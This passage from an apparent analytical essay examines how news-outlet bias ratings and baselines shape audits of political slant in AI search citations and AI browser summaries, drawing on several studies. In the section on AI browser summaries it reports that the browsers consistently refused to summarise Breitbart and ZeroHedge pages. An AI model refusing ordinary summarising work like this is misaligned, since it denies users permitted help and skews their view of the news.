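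r = (1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 36 + 36) / (4 + 72) = 72 / 76 = 0.95

The raters agree no better than before about the four outlets in the middle. If an AI system mostly cites outlets like those four, the figure of 0.95 is almost no help in judging how much its score depends on the choice of rater.

In *LLMs Left, right, and center*, Hernandes and Corsi (2024) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the web addresses of 5,877 news sources that MBFC had rated, and asked it to place each source on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. GPT-4 declined to rate about two-thirds of them. Its ratings of the rest had a correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's, but the correlation was lower within each of MBFC's groups: 0.12 among sources on the left, 0.61 among those in the centre and 0.43 among those on the right.

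The centre does best here partly because the study's centre group spans three labels (centre-left, centre and centre-right), while the left and right groups span only two each. The grouping doesn't explain why the left did so much worse than the right, and the study leaves that question open. For news agencies such as the Associated Press (41 sources), the correlation was just 0.28 and not statistically significant.

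### The Associated Press

Raters disagree about how to label the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose stories appear in newspapers across the country. AllSides has changed its own label for AP several times.

AllSides' *Associated Press* page lists reviews going back to 2018, many of which placed AP on the border between two categories. In September 2020, AllSides rated AP's politics section lean left but kept AP as a whole at centre. Two years later, it replaced both ratings with a single lean left rating for AP's political news. AllSides explained that readers had seen AP's logo in the centre column of its chart and assumed that the rating applied to political coverage. So AP's main label moved left in 2022 because AllSides had changed what the label described.

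Six later reviews show how much the scores vary:

| Date | Method | Score | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Blind survey of 1,009 people | −1.30 | Lean left |
| October 2024 | Blind survey of 707 people | −3.72 | Left |
| November 2024 | Editorial review | −2.67 | Lean left |
| December 2024 | Blind survey of 761 people | −2.03 | Lean left |
| April 2025 | Editorial review | −3.02 | Left |
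| May 2026 | Editorial review | −2.98 | Lean left |

After the October survey and the November review, AllSides moved AP's overall rating from lean left (−1.3) to left (−3.1). It said that it had seen AP's content moving further left over time. That may be true, but the survey results vary too much to establish it. The two surveys from late 2024 were two months apart and differ by 1.69 points, most of the width of the lean-left category. AP's journalism is unlikely to have changed that much between October and December, even with a presidential election in between. Differences in the articles and the respondents are a more plausible explanation.

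In May 2026 AP crossed the cut-off again, in the other direction. AllSides' *AP’s Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports that a new panel gave it −2.98 and that the overall rating, a weighted average of two years of reviews, went from −3.02 to −2.93. (AllSides calls this a shift of 0.05, but the difference is 0.09.) Four of the six panellists put AP in the left category. The two who lean left themselves gave it −2.5 and −2.2, which moved the panel's average just to the right of −3. If any one panellist had scored AP 0.12 points further left, the average would have been −3.00 and the panel would have rated AP "left".

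The panel agreed that the new label didn't mean AP's reporting had moved to the right. Part of the discussion was about what kind of left-wing slant AP has. One panellist argued that in a story about executives joining Trump in China, a truly left outlet would have treated Apple's Tim Cook about as harshly as Elon Musk, but AP had been much gentler with Cook. The distinction makes sense, but it can't justify a line at exactly −3.

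Many researchers use the labels and discard the scores, which turns small changes into large ones. In their comparison with AllSides, Yang and colleagues coded "left" as −1 and "lean left" as −0.5. With that coding, AP's move in 2026 would count as half a point on a scale from −1 to +1. AP's score changed by 0.09 on a scale that runs to −6, which is equivalent to 0.015 on the −1 to +1 scale, or about a thirty-third as much.

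Other raters label AP differently. Media Bias/Fact Check's (MBFC) *Associated Press (AP News)*, last updated in April 2026, rates it "left-center" with a score of −2.1. That category starts at −2.0, so AP is only just outside "least biased". Ad Fontes Media's *AP* page labels it "middle" with a score of −2.59. These scores are close to AllSides' −2.93, but they can't be compared directly because the scales end at 10 for MBFC, 42 for Ad Fontes and 6 for AllSides. An auditor who sorts sources into left, centre and right would count AP as left using AllSides or MBFC and as centre using Ad Fontes.

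Ad Fontes's overall score for AP may also lag behind the company's recent judgments, because it includes older articles. The 25 most recent items on AP's page have an average bias score of about −3.8, which is further left than the overall score but still well within the middle category.

DomainDemo has scores but no labels, so an auditor has to choose the cut-offs. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* sets them at −0.33 and +0.33. CNN (−0.132) then counts as centre, and the Massachusetts local news site wickedlocal.com (−0.387) counts as left-leaning. MBFC, however, rates CNN "left-center" (−3.6).

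### WIRED, the Washington Times and The Economist

AllSides' own methods can give the same publication scores more than a category apart. The technology magazine WIRED scored −0.31 in the December 2024 survey and −4.07 after two panel reviews. The Washington Times, a conservative newspaper, scored 0.04 in the same survey and 2.57 from a panel, but AllSides kept its existing rating of 2.00, lean right. An auditor would treat both publications as centrist based on the survey scores but put them on opposite sides based on the final ratings.

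The choice of articles probably explains much of the difference between WIRED's ratings. The panels concentrated on its political coverage, but much of what the magazine publishes is about technology. If an assistant cites WIRED on battery chemistry, the survey score may well be the better guide. The panels also knew which publication they were rating, while the survey respondents didn't, and knowing the name may make reviewers more confident that a publication leans one way. But AP doesn't fit that explanation, because the blind survey of October 2024 placed it further left than the panel did a month later.

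Raters can differ on an outlet without any of them having made a mistake. Hernandes and Corsi report that MBFC placed The Economist in the centre, AllSides and Ad Fontes placed it slightly to the left, and GPT-4 rated it centre-right. The justification GPT-4 gave when asked was the magazine's support for free markets and internationalism, though its answer also mentioned some socially liberal positions.

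An outlet's rating depends partly on how the rater combines economics with social values. MBFC's current formula gives each 35% of the total. An outlet with +5 for economics ("classical liberalism" in MBFC's terms) and −5 for social values would get 1.75 − 1.75 = 0 from those two components. If its reporting and editorials also scored zero, it would be rated "least biased", despite having firm views on both subjects. A rater who cared mainly about taxes and regulation would place the same outlet on the right, and one who cared mainly about abortion or immigration might place it on the left.

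### When the method changes

AllSides publishes a history of its reviews of AP, but changes at MBFC are harder to follow. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* that if reviewers apply MBFC's 2025 formula strictly, older and newer ratings can't be compared, and that no archive of the earlier data exists. They found MBFC in 372 of the 10,642 papers they collected by following citations, and none of those they examined mentioned the change in formula.

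CNN gives some idea of what a new formula can do. The 2024 version of MBFC's methodology page used CNN as its worked example. It averaged four scores, for wording, sourcing, story choice and political affiliation:

(4 + 4 + 9 + 5) / 4 = 5.50

An older rating page placed CNN 5.50 points to the left and called this a moderate left bias. On the current scale, that score would be "left", whereas CNN's newer score of −3.6 is "left-center". CNN may have changed in the meantime, and the old and new points may not be equivalent. Someone using only the ratings to compare an AI system's citations before and after 2025 couldn't tell these explanations apart.

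Combining several agencies' ratings can hide such problems. *MurkySky* (2025), a study of news on the social network Bluesky, merges ratings from MBFC, AllSides and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. Where the ratings conflict, it gives priority to MBFC's, then AllSides', then NewsGuard's. This gives every outlet a single label and covers more outlets than any one agency would. But the merged table doesn't show where the agencies disagreed, and two outlets with the same label may have been rated by agencies that define the centre differently.

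### The dispute over Ad Fontes, and what agreement can't settle

Some critics think a rater's errors all favour one side. The Media Research Center published a report accusing Ad Fontes of being rigged to favour left-wing outlets and, according to the conservative Daily Wire, of giving conservative ones poor grades. The Daily Wire's article also addressed Vanessa Otero's claim that her three reviewers agree on a score "99% of the time", though some of that agreement comes from their discussions.

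Ad Fontes Media rejected the charge of bias in *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* and said that it was non-partisan. It also mentioned recent criticism from The Young Turks, a left-wing programme that it rates as hyper-partisan. Complaints from both sides are poor evidence of balance, because a rater well to the left of centre could still annoy The Young Turks.

Lower grades for conservative outlets don't prove the Media Research Center's case, because they could reflect either prejudiced analysts or real differences in accuracy. Telling these apart would require an independent check of the articles. On the left-right scale, Ad Fontes shows no obvious favouritism among the eight outlets in Arnold and Küpfer's study. It places the four left-wing outlets an average of 15.6 points to the left and the four right-wing ones 14.9 points to the right, but eight outlets chosen for another purpose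 can't settle the matter. A conservative who considers AP left-wing will also think that a rater who puts it in the middle is too lenient.

Asking another rater doesn't help much. Van Zandt, who owns and runs MBFC, rates Ad Fontes Media "least biased" and calls its methodology sound (*Ad Fontes Media*, 2018, updated July 2026), but this is one rater's opinion of another. Citing *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) doesn't help either, because the study found agreement on the quality of news sites, and raters could agree about quality while disagreeing about slant.

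Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that raters agree because they have absorbed the same conventional ideas about the media. They trace these ideas to a decades-long conservative campaign against the press. That history is contestable, and their description of MBFC as one person's opinions goes a little too far, since a different reviewer signed the latest update on AP. But even if both claims are wrong, comparing two raters won't reveal an error they share.

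GPT-4's performance supports the worry, because it matched MBFC's ranking closely with only web addresses to go on. A rater can evidently reproduce much of that ranking from outlets' reputations without reading any articles, though GPT-4 may also have seen MBFC's ratings in its training data. Arnold and Küpfer's coders provide some evidence against the worry, because they read articles without knowing the source and still arrived at a similar order. Their scores support the order of a few clearly partisan outlets, but they put the right-wing ones much closer to neutral than MBFC does.

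## Does an outlet's rating describe the particular article or text being judged?

Even if every rater gave the Associated Press the same score, that score would describe the agency's output as a whole, whereas an AI system cites or summarises particular articles. An auditor who gives each article its outlet's rating infers the slant of one article from the outlet's average, a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The more an outlet's articles differ in slant, the more misleading this can be.

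### A correct rating can give a wrong score

Suppose an outlet publishes ten articles whose true positions are −6, −6, −5, −5, −4, −3, −2, 0, 0 and +1. Their average is −3, so a rating of −3 is correct for the outlet. The articles at −6 are opinion columns, and the ones at 0 are a report on unemployment figures and a wire story about a flood. An assistant that cites only the two neutral articles gets a citation-weighted score of −3, which is three points too far left. An assistant that cites only the two columns gets the same score, which is three points too far right.

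With several outlets, the total error is

S − T = Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − cᵢ)

Here T is the score the auditor would get by judging every cited article separately, and cᵢ is the average position of the articles that the system cites from outlet i. If the system picked articles at random, cᵢ would approach the outlet's average as the number of citations grew, and correct outlet ratings would give a score close to T. But an assistant picks articles that answer a question. If most users ask for facts, it may cite only an outlet's straight news and never its opinion columns, and asking more questions won't remove the error.

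The problem is especially obvious with wire copy. If a site rated −3 and a site rated +3 both carry the same agency report about a flood, an auditor using outlet ratings scores the citation −3 or +3 depending on which site the assistant linked to.

### How much articles differ within an outlet

Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, tested three assumptions: that articles follow their outlet's leaning, that labellers' own politics don't affect their labels, and that an outlet's leaning is stable across topics. Using articles that people had labelled individually, they concluded that these assumptions "could be invalid even for a small dataset". This is a warning for auditors, who also need to know how large the errors are.

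*Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much slant varies within and between outlets. Two paid experts rated 3,759 randomly chosen articles that about 100 large American news sites had published in 2019, on a scale from −3 (very left-wing) to +3 (very right-wing). They saw the title and text but not the outlet's name. The sample covered only politics and public affairs, so sports reports and recipes can't explain the results. About 70% of the variance in slant was between articles in the same outlet, and about 30% was between outlets. These figures exclude variance from disagreement between the raters, which would have exaggerated the differences within outlets.

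If outlets account for 30% of the variance, the correlation between an article's slant and its outlet's true average is

√0.30 ≈ 0.55

Even a perfect outlet rating would explain only 30% of the variance in slant between articles. The typical distance between an article's slant and its outlet's average is √0.70 ≈ 0.84 of its typical distance from the average of all articles, so knowing the outlet reduces the typical error in guessing an article's slant by only about 16%.

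The researchers then trained a language model on the experts' ratings and used it to score about a million articles. The average New York Times article was 0.88 points to the left of the average Fox News article, but at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the opposite way from the outlet's average. Opinion pieces and national news were much more slanted than local news, international news and other non-opinion articles.

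Both experts described themselves as weakly liberal, which matters if Ganguly and colleagues are right about labellers' politics. Braghieri and colleagues checked the model's scores against Ad Fontes Media's ratings of 512 of the same articles and found a correlation of 0.83. This supports the order in which the scores rank the articles, but not where they place the neutral point. The estimate of 70% doesn't depend on the neutral point, because moving every score by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged.

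Outlet ratings can still be good estimates of an outlet's average slant, even when they are poor estimates of a single article's slant. When the researchers averaged their article scores for each outlet, the averages correlated at 0.87 with an established set of outlet scores.

### The same outlet on different topics

The slant of an outlet's articles depends partly on their subject. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 140,000 articles that ten large publishers displayed prominently on their homepages in 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored each article from −5 (aligned with Democrats) to +5 (aligned with Republicans) without information about the publisher. The New York Times leaned left on the environment but was fairly neutral on technology, while Fox News leaned right on both. The Wall Street Journal scored as the most neutral of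 the ten, which the researchers attribute to its heavy coverage of business. An auditor who uses one rating for the New York Times would therefore treat its articles on technology and on the environment as equally left-wing.

Headlines also differed in slant from their articles. In political coverage, the articles leaned slightly towards Democrats, but the headlines were close to neutral. Ten of the twelve items from each outlet in the AllSides blind survey of February 2023 were headlines, so an assistant that reads and cites whole articles uses different material from what the respondents rated.

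All these scores come from a language model, and the evidence that it judges slant correctly is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Three doctoral students in communication rated 50 of the articles. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.76 on average, and GPT-4o's correlated with theirs at 0.80. But Haider and colleagues chose the 50 articles to cover the whole range of lean and tone evenly, so strongly partisan articles were much more common in the test than in the news, which inflates the correlations. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, its new scores correlated with the first set at 0.99, which is evidence that it scores consistently but not that its scores are valid.

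GPT-4o's scores may also partly reflect an article's topic. The researchers report that it tends to code articles supporting social justice movements as Democratic-leaning even when they neither endorse nor criticise a party. An outlet could then seem to lean left on a subject just because Democrats talk about it more. This can't explain everything, since the New York Times and Fox News leaned in opposite directions on the environment, but it could explain some of the differences between topics.

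### Partisans read different articles from the same outlet

Readers can also be selective within an outlet. A conservative who rarely agrees with the New York Times may still share its occasional criticism of a Democratic mayor. Some researchers call the result a curation bubble, in which people mostly see articles that suit their side, including selected ones from the other side's outlets.

Braghieri and colleagues measured how much of the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' news consumption on Facebook is missed by outlet averages. Their index compares the average slant of the articles each group consumes, and runs from −1 to +1. It was 0.16 when they used each article's own score and 0.10 when they gave every article its outlet's average, so outlet averages missed about a third of the difference. In a separate panel of people whose browsing a research firm recorded, Republicans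 and Democrats who went directly to an outlet's homepage chose different outlets but read articles of similar slant within each one. Those who arrived through social media also differed in the slant of what they read within the same outlet.

In this respect, an AI assistant that searches for individual articles is more like a social media feed than a homepage. It is therefore risky to assume that assistants pick representative articles, though the resemblance doesn't prove that they pick unrepresentative ones.

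Selective sharing also affects audience scores. DomainDemo does not account for how often a person shares a site, so a Republican who shared a single conservative column from the New York Times moves the paper's score to the right as much as one who shared its news every day. On Facebook, Braghieri and colleagues found that extreme articles were four times as likely as moderate ones to circulate widely. If Twitter was similar, an outlet's audience score depends disproportionately on its least typical articles.

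### Classifiers that learn the house style

An auditor could avoid outlet ratings by scoring the text with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. But the easiest way to label the examples is to give every article its outlet's label. *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a Dutch dataset, contains 103,812 articles labelled partisan or non-partisan based on their publisher. Such labels carry some information because outlets differ on average, but a classifier can also learn to predict them by recognising the outlet.

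*Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) looked for this shortcut in six kinds of classifier, using 27,327 articles from a dataset introduced in *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020). The classifiers were trained to label articles as left, centre or right, and were correct 78% to 87% of the time. The researchers then retrained only the final step of each classifier to name the outlet. This step named the correct outlet for 54% to 78% of articles, so the classifiers had kept a lot of information about where an article came from.

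Many of the clues had nothing to do with politics. Politico's articles sometimes included the sentence "You can unsubscribe at any time." Fox News used pairs of dashes, and USA Today often opened with the name of a city. To test whether the classifiers relied on such clues, the researchers added a single sentence typical of one outlet to the start of an article from an outlet with a different label. This changed the verdict of BERT, a widely used language model, in an average of 62% of cases. That figure exaggerates the effect of a typical clue, because it covers only the most effective half of the standard sentences and the most effective 5% of the stylistic fragments. It is still strong evidence that the classifier relied on nonpolitical clues, since adding a sentence about unsubscribing doesn't change an article's politics.

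Baly and colleagues anticipated the danger and tested their classifier on articles from outlets it hadn't seen in training. They also trained it with a method that penalises it for being able to identify the outlet, which prevents it from succeeding just by recognising Politico. The labels are still in dispute. Baly and colleagues say that AllSides labels individual articles, while Chun and colleagues say that each article inherited its outlet's label. If Chun and colleagues are right, even a perfect result on unfamiliar outlets would show only that the classifier can predict how AllSides rates an outlet.

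When Chun and colleagues built classifiers that suppress clues about the source, accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 68%. The classifiers may have lost either an illegitimate shortcut or real political signals that are typical of certain outlets, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Accuracy against outlet labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

An AI system's answer has no outlet, but a classifier trained on outlet ratings must still label it. The classifier might label a chatbot's summary "centre" because it opens with a city name and uses short, plain sentences, like many articles from centre-rated outlets. An auditor would then mistake the summary's style for its political slant. *Modeling Political Orientation of Social Media Posts* (2023) makes a similar inference about human writing, using AllSides ratings of 422 news domains to infer the political leanings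 of social media posts.

Researchers can also use outlet ratings to choose the examples of neutral writing that an AI system learns from. *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021) uses sets of three articles, one each from publishers that AllSides rates as left-wing, right-wing and centrist, and follows earlier research in treating centrist publishers as free of bias. A program trained on such data learns to write like the outlets AllSides calls centrist, including whatever slant they have. The study's test is better than its training data in this respect because it uses articles in which people had marked the biased passages.

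In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rewrite 13,508 New York Times articles to be more engaging. The new versions were also more politically polarising on average. An auditor who gave both versions the New York Times rating would have missed this change, which is why the text itself needs a score. GPT-4o-mini also scored the articles in this part of the study, which is a weakness, although the researchers checked its scores against human ratings of about 1,000 articles.

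Outlet ratings can still help researchers choose which texts to label. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, used AllSides and Ad Fontes ratings only to balance their sample politically, then had language models label 48,330 sentences for biased wording. They cite an earlier finding that only about 10% of sentences in a sample of news articles were biased, so even an accurate score for an article may not describe the sentence an assistant takes from it. Solaiman (2025), in *BiasLab*, had crowdworkers judge 300 articles directly, with separate scales for attitudes to Democrats and to Republicans, and used outlet ratings only as a comparison.

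### AI browser summaries

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, used both outlet ratings and text scores. They collected 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and had the browsers Google Chrome (with Gemini), Microsoft Edge (with Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet summarise each one, producing 41,331 summaries. On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a less biased summary, while 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one.

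The researchers divided the outlets into left, centre and right using MBFC scores, with cut-offs at −3.5 and +3.5. MBFC's own centre band runs from −1.9 to +1.9. The Associated Press (−2.1) and CBS News (+2.2) therefore count as centre in this study, while CNN, NBC News and the Guardian, all at −3.6, only just count as left. MBFC puts the Associated Press and CNN in the same "left-center" band.

The researchers had GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, score the text of every article and summary from −2 (very left) to +2 (very right), so the main finding doesn't depend on those cut-offs. The cut-offs affect only comparisons between groups of outlets. For example, 62% of right-leaning articles from left-wing outlets received a more neutral summary, compared with 42% of those from centrist outlets. Using MBFC's own centre band would remove 1,997 Associated Press and CBS News articles from the centrist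 group.

The two kinds of score also show how badly outlet labels can fit articles. Outlets labelled left or right supplied 9,076 articles, but GPT-5.2 scored only 5,396 articles in the whole study as left-leaning or right-leaning. So it scored at least 3,680 of the articles from those outlets (41%) as neutral based on their text, even though every article had a political headline.

The finding of reduced bias depends on GPT-5.2's judgment. Two people labelled 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them on ideological bias 80% of the time. The two people agreed with each other 79% of the time, so the model did about as well as could be expected. But GPT-5.2 rated about two-thirds of all the texts neutral. If the sample was similar, a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

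Labelling errors can also make bias seem to fall. Suppose GPT-5.2 mistakenly calls a neutral article left-leaning and then labels its summary correctly. The pair counts as a reduction in bias, although the summary changed nothing. Mistakes in the other direction count as added bias, so the net change is a better guide than the share of biased articles with milder summaries. The study's totals give it:

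| GPT-5.2's label | Articles | Edge summaries | Chrome summaries | Comet summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 2,182 | 2,294 | 2,666 |
| Neutral | 8,381 | 10,303 | 9,350 | 8,642 |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 1,292 | 2,133 | 2,469 |

Edge had a large effect and Chrome a moderate one. The claim that Comet reduced bias is weak. Comet made 19% of right-leaning articles more neutral, but the number of right-leaning texts fell by only eight because it gave other articles right-leaning summaries.

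Edge's summaries were more neutral than the articles, but the number of right-leaning texts fell by 48% and the number of left-leaning ones by only 25%. The average score therefore moved slightly to the left, from −0.02 for the articles to −0.06 for the summaries. Xia and colleagues suggest that Edge may be biased towards softening pro-Republican content.

The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to judge the author's own framing and to ignore views that the author merely quotes, paraphrases or describes. A column may say that a tax is theft, while its summary says that the columnist considers the tax theft. Under these instructions, the column counts as slanted but the summary can count as neutral, even though both give the reader the same one-sided argument. This is a reasonable way to judge the summariser's own voice, but a poor measure of whether readers get a more balanced account.

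The researchers had also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped them because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their pages. Refusing to summarise certain outlets could itself be a form of slant, and comparing articles with their summaries can't detect it.

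## What do the news outlets an AI system cites show about its slant?

A count of the outlets an AI system cites shows which publishers the system sends people to, but not how slanted the cited articles are. An assistant that never cited a conservative newspaper would be leaving something out, whatever the politics of the articles it did cite. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang counted citations on a large scale and concluded that they "display a pronounced liberal bias". That conclusion depends on how Yang labels the outlets and on what mix of outlets a system without slant would cite.

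### Yang's count

The data come from AI Search Arena, a platform where people put a question to two AI search models at once and pick the better answer. Over seven weeks between March and May 2025, it recorded 24,069 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, whose answers contained 366,087 citations. The questions came from users, which is an advantage over audits in which researchers write the prompts. But most of the questions were unrelated to politics, covering topics such as AI models, share prices, diets, song lyrics and fights between fictional characters.

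Yang compared the cited websites with a list of news outlets and found that 32,865 citations, or 9%, went to news. DomainDemo had audience scores for outlets that received 98.6% of those citations. Yang classed outlets with scores below −0.33 as left-leaning, those above +0.33 as right-leaning and those in between as centre.

| Company | News citations | Left | Centre | Right | Left minus right |
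| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 7,643 | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 14.2 points |
| Google | 5,396 | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 25.5 points |
| Perplexity | 19,826 | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 22.4 points |

The paper's text reverses the table's centre shares for Google and Perplexity, giving 75.2% for Google and 72.8% for Perplexity. This is almost certainly a slip, because Google's three shares would then add up to 102.3% and Perplexity's to 97.6%. With the table's figures, the totals are 99.9% and 100.0%. The slip doesn't affect the left and right shares.

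Even with these labels held constant, the companies' ranking depends on how slant is calculated. OpenAI's models look the least slanted when slant is measured by the difference between left-leaning and right-leaning citations, but the most slanted when it is measured by the ratio. They cite 48 left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one, compared with about 33 for Google and 20 for Perplexity.

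Yang supports the verdict of liberal bias with the fact that left-leaning and centre outlets together receive over 98% of the citations, but most of those citations go to the centre. One could just as well group the centre with right-leaning outlets, which together receive about three-quarters of Google's and Perplexity's citations and even more of OpenAI's. Yang also lists the 20 outlets that each company's models cite unusually often compared with the other two companies' models, and describes these outlets as "overwhelmingly left-leaning". By the paper's own labels, 14 of the 60 are left-leaning, 45 are centre and one has no label.

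Yang ran a regression on 9,098 answers to questions in English to check whether the users' questions could explain the pattern. The topic of a question made no significant difference to the share of left-leaning news, and Yang infers that the pattern comes mainly from the systems. The data contain too few political questions to extend that inference to them. All the variables together explain only 12% of the variation in the left-leaning share.

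In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, the outlets' political leaning was not significantly associated with which answer users preferred.

### Who counts as left-leaning

A DomainDemo score of −0.33 means that Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to have shared a site at least once. The New York Times, CNN, the Guardian and NPR all have scores closer to zero, so Yang counts them as centre, along with the Daily Mail. Many American conservatives would find this absurd, and AllSides puts the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian on the left.

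The left-leaning group has stranger members, including the French newspaper Le Monde, the Spanish newspaper El País, the Russian business site rbc.ru and the Chinese portal sina.com.cn, although two other Chinese portals, Sohu and 163.com, count as centre. It also includes Know Your Meme, which documents internet jokes, and BioMed Central, which publishes medical journals. These labels correctly describe which Americans shared the sites. But an American who shares Le Monde probably reads French or follows European news, and most such people may well be Democrats, whatever the paper's position in French politics.

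Foreign outlets account for most of the left-leaning citations among each company's 20 most-cited outlets: 3.9 of 6.1 percentage points for OpenAI, 4.6 of 5.6 for Google and 2.8 of 3.6 for Perplexity. Most left-leaning citations went to outlets outside these lists, where the foreign share may differ.

The regression supports the same conclusion, though. Answers to users in Russia and in Mexico had about 10 percentage points more left-leaning news than answers to users in the United States. Those users probably asked about matters that foreign outlets cover, and American Democrats share those outlets more than Republicans do. This seems more likely than that a search system favors the Democratic Party more when its user is in Russia.

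### Re-scoring the same citations

Re-scoring keeps the citations fixed and changes only the labels. The Associated Press (AP) is the obvious place to start because it receives 12.2% of OpenAI's news citations and raters disagree about it. Yang's cut-offs make it centre. If AP alone moves to the left, OpenAI's left share becomes

14.5% + 12.2% = 26.7%

and its centre share falls from 85.2% to 73.0%. Google's models cite AP less, so their left share rises only from 26.3% to 28.3%, and Perplexity's rises from 23.6% to 24.5%. OpenAI has overtaken Perplexity, and no system has changed a single citation.

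AllSides' own labels can have the same effect over time. Suppose an auditor counts only outlets that AllSides labels "left" and leaves out "lean left". Until May 2026 that count would have included AP. When AllSides moved AP across the cut-off that month, the count would have lost all 12.2 points. AP's numerical score changed by only 0.09, so an auditor who used the scores instead would have seen OpenAI's citation-weighted score change by

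0.122 × 0.09 ≈ 0.01

on a scale from −6 to +6.

The two references also differ on outlets other than AP. AllSides' *Media Bias* page lists the Guardian as left, Business Insider as lean left and Reuters as centre. Separate AllSides pages label Axios lean left and The Atlantic left. The table shows these and other outlets among OpenAI's 20 most-cited.

| Outlet | Share of OpenAI's news citations | Yang's label | AllSides label |
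| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | 22.8% | Centre | Centre |
| Associated Press | 12.2% | Centre | Lean left (left until May 2026) |
| Axios | 6.7% | Centre | Lean left |
| The Atlantic | 1.5% | Left | Left |
| BBC | 0.8% | Centre | Centre |
| The Guardian | 0.6% | Centre | Left |
| Business Insider | 0.4% | Centre | Lean left |

If these seven outlets get their AllSides labels and every other outlet keeps Yang's, OpenAI's left share becomes

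14.5% + 12.2% + 6.7% + 0.6% + 0.4% = 34.4%

which is more than double the original figure. The narrower count of outlets labelled "left" goes the other way. For these seven outlets it would have been 14.3% in April 2026 and 2.1% in June.

The same exercise for Perplexity moves the New York Times, CNN, AP and Business Insider to the left and gives 28.7%. For Google it moves only AP and gives 28.3%. OpenAI would go from the least left-leaning of the three to the most. That reversal is uncertain because the seven outlets in the table cover 45% of OpenAI's news citations, while the outlets with AllSides labels here cover about 10% of Perplexity's and 2% of Google's. Labelling the rest could change the order again. OpenAI's score is also the most sensitive to individual labels, since its 20 most-cited outlets receive 67.3% of its news citations, against 31.9% for Google and 28.5% for Perplexity.

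This does not make 34.4% the correct figure. AllSides says its AP rating applies only to US political news, and many AI Search Arena users asked about sport or technology. An AP report on a tennis final would count as left-leaning under the re-scoring, as a Le Monde report on one does under Yang's labels.

### Four baselines

Even if everyone agreed on the labels, an auditor would still need a baseline for how often an unbiased system would cite left-leaning and right-leaning sources. Yang doesn't set one out, and calling a surplus of left-leaning sources a bias in effect assumes that the two should be cited equally.

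The lean relative to a baseline is

lean = (L − R) − (Lb − Rb)

where L and R are the system's left and right shares, and Lb and Rb are the baseline's. A positive result means the system leans left. Take a system that gives 30% of its citations to left-leaning outlets, 60% to the centre and 10% to right-leaning ones, so that L − R is 20 points. With invented figures for the baselines, the same system gets four different verdicts:

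| Baseline | Left | Centre | Right | Left minus right | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal left and right | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | Leans left by 20 points |
| Supply of news | 40% | 30% | 30% | 10 | Leans left by 10 points |
| Supply weighted by reliability | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | No lean |
| Ordinary search results | 35% | 55% | 10% | 25 | Leans right by 5 points |

An equal split between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets is easy to understand and needs no extra data. It suits a product that promises a balanced set of perspectives, as AllSides does for its homepage, but is less suitable for a system meant to find the best answer to a question, because the two groups may not publish equal amounts of useful reporting on every subject.

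The supply of news is the mix of articles a system would cite if it picked relevant ones at random. To measure it, an auditor has to decide whether to count articles or outlets. Counting articles would give a website that published a thousand short posts a thousand times the weight of one that published a single long investigation, while counting outlets would weight them equally.

Weighting by reliability is meant to fix that. The third row of the table starts from the supply in the second and gives left-leaning articles an average weight of 0.75, centre articles 1 and right-leaning articles 0.5. That turns 40, 30 and 30 into 30, 30 and 15, or 40%, 40% and 20% of the new total. Most users presumably want sources they can trust, and this baseline comes closest to that. But if the people who rate reliability are harsher on conservative outlets than the evidence justifies, their bias will carry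 over into the baseline and make a left-slanting system look fair.

Ordinary search results are the most practical baseline. An auditor can put the same questions to a search engine on the same day and compare the sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes such a comparison, in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard checked how often AI answers and search results pointed to state-controlled or state-aligned media. The rates were largely similar, so the chatbots were mostly no worse than search, whereas a baseline of zero would have counted every such citation against them.

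Search engines are an imperfect baseline because they may lean too. Yang cites earlier research in which Google tended to show more left-leaning sources. AI search systems usually contain a search engine, so comparing them with one is a good way to isolate the slant the language model adds, but a poor way to judge the slant of the whole product.

The choice of baseline can reverse the direction of the slant an audit finds. Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* describes an audit in which Jaidka and Furniturewala sent over 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to Google News and to a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI tool was slightly less left-leaning overall than Google News, so it leaned slightly to the right if Google News is the baseline. Yang's introduction cites the same audit as evidence that AI search leans left, which is also correct if the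 baseline is an equal split between left and right.

### An Icelandic system that leaned right

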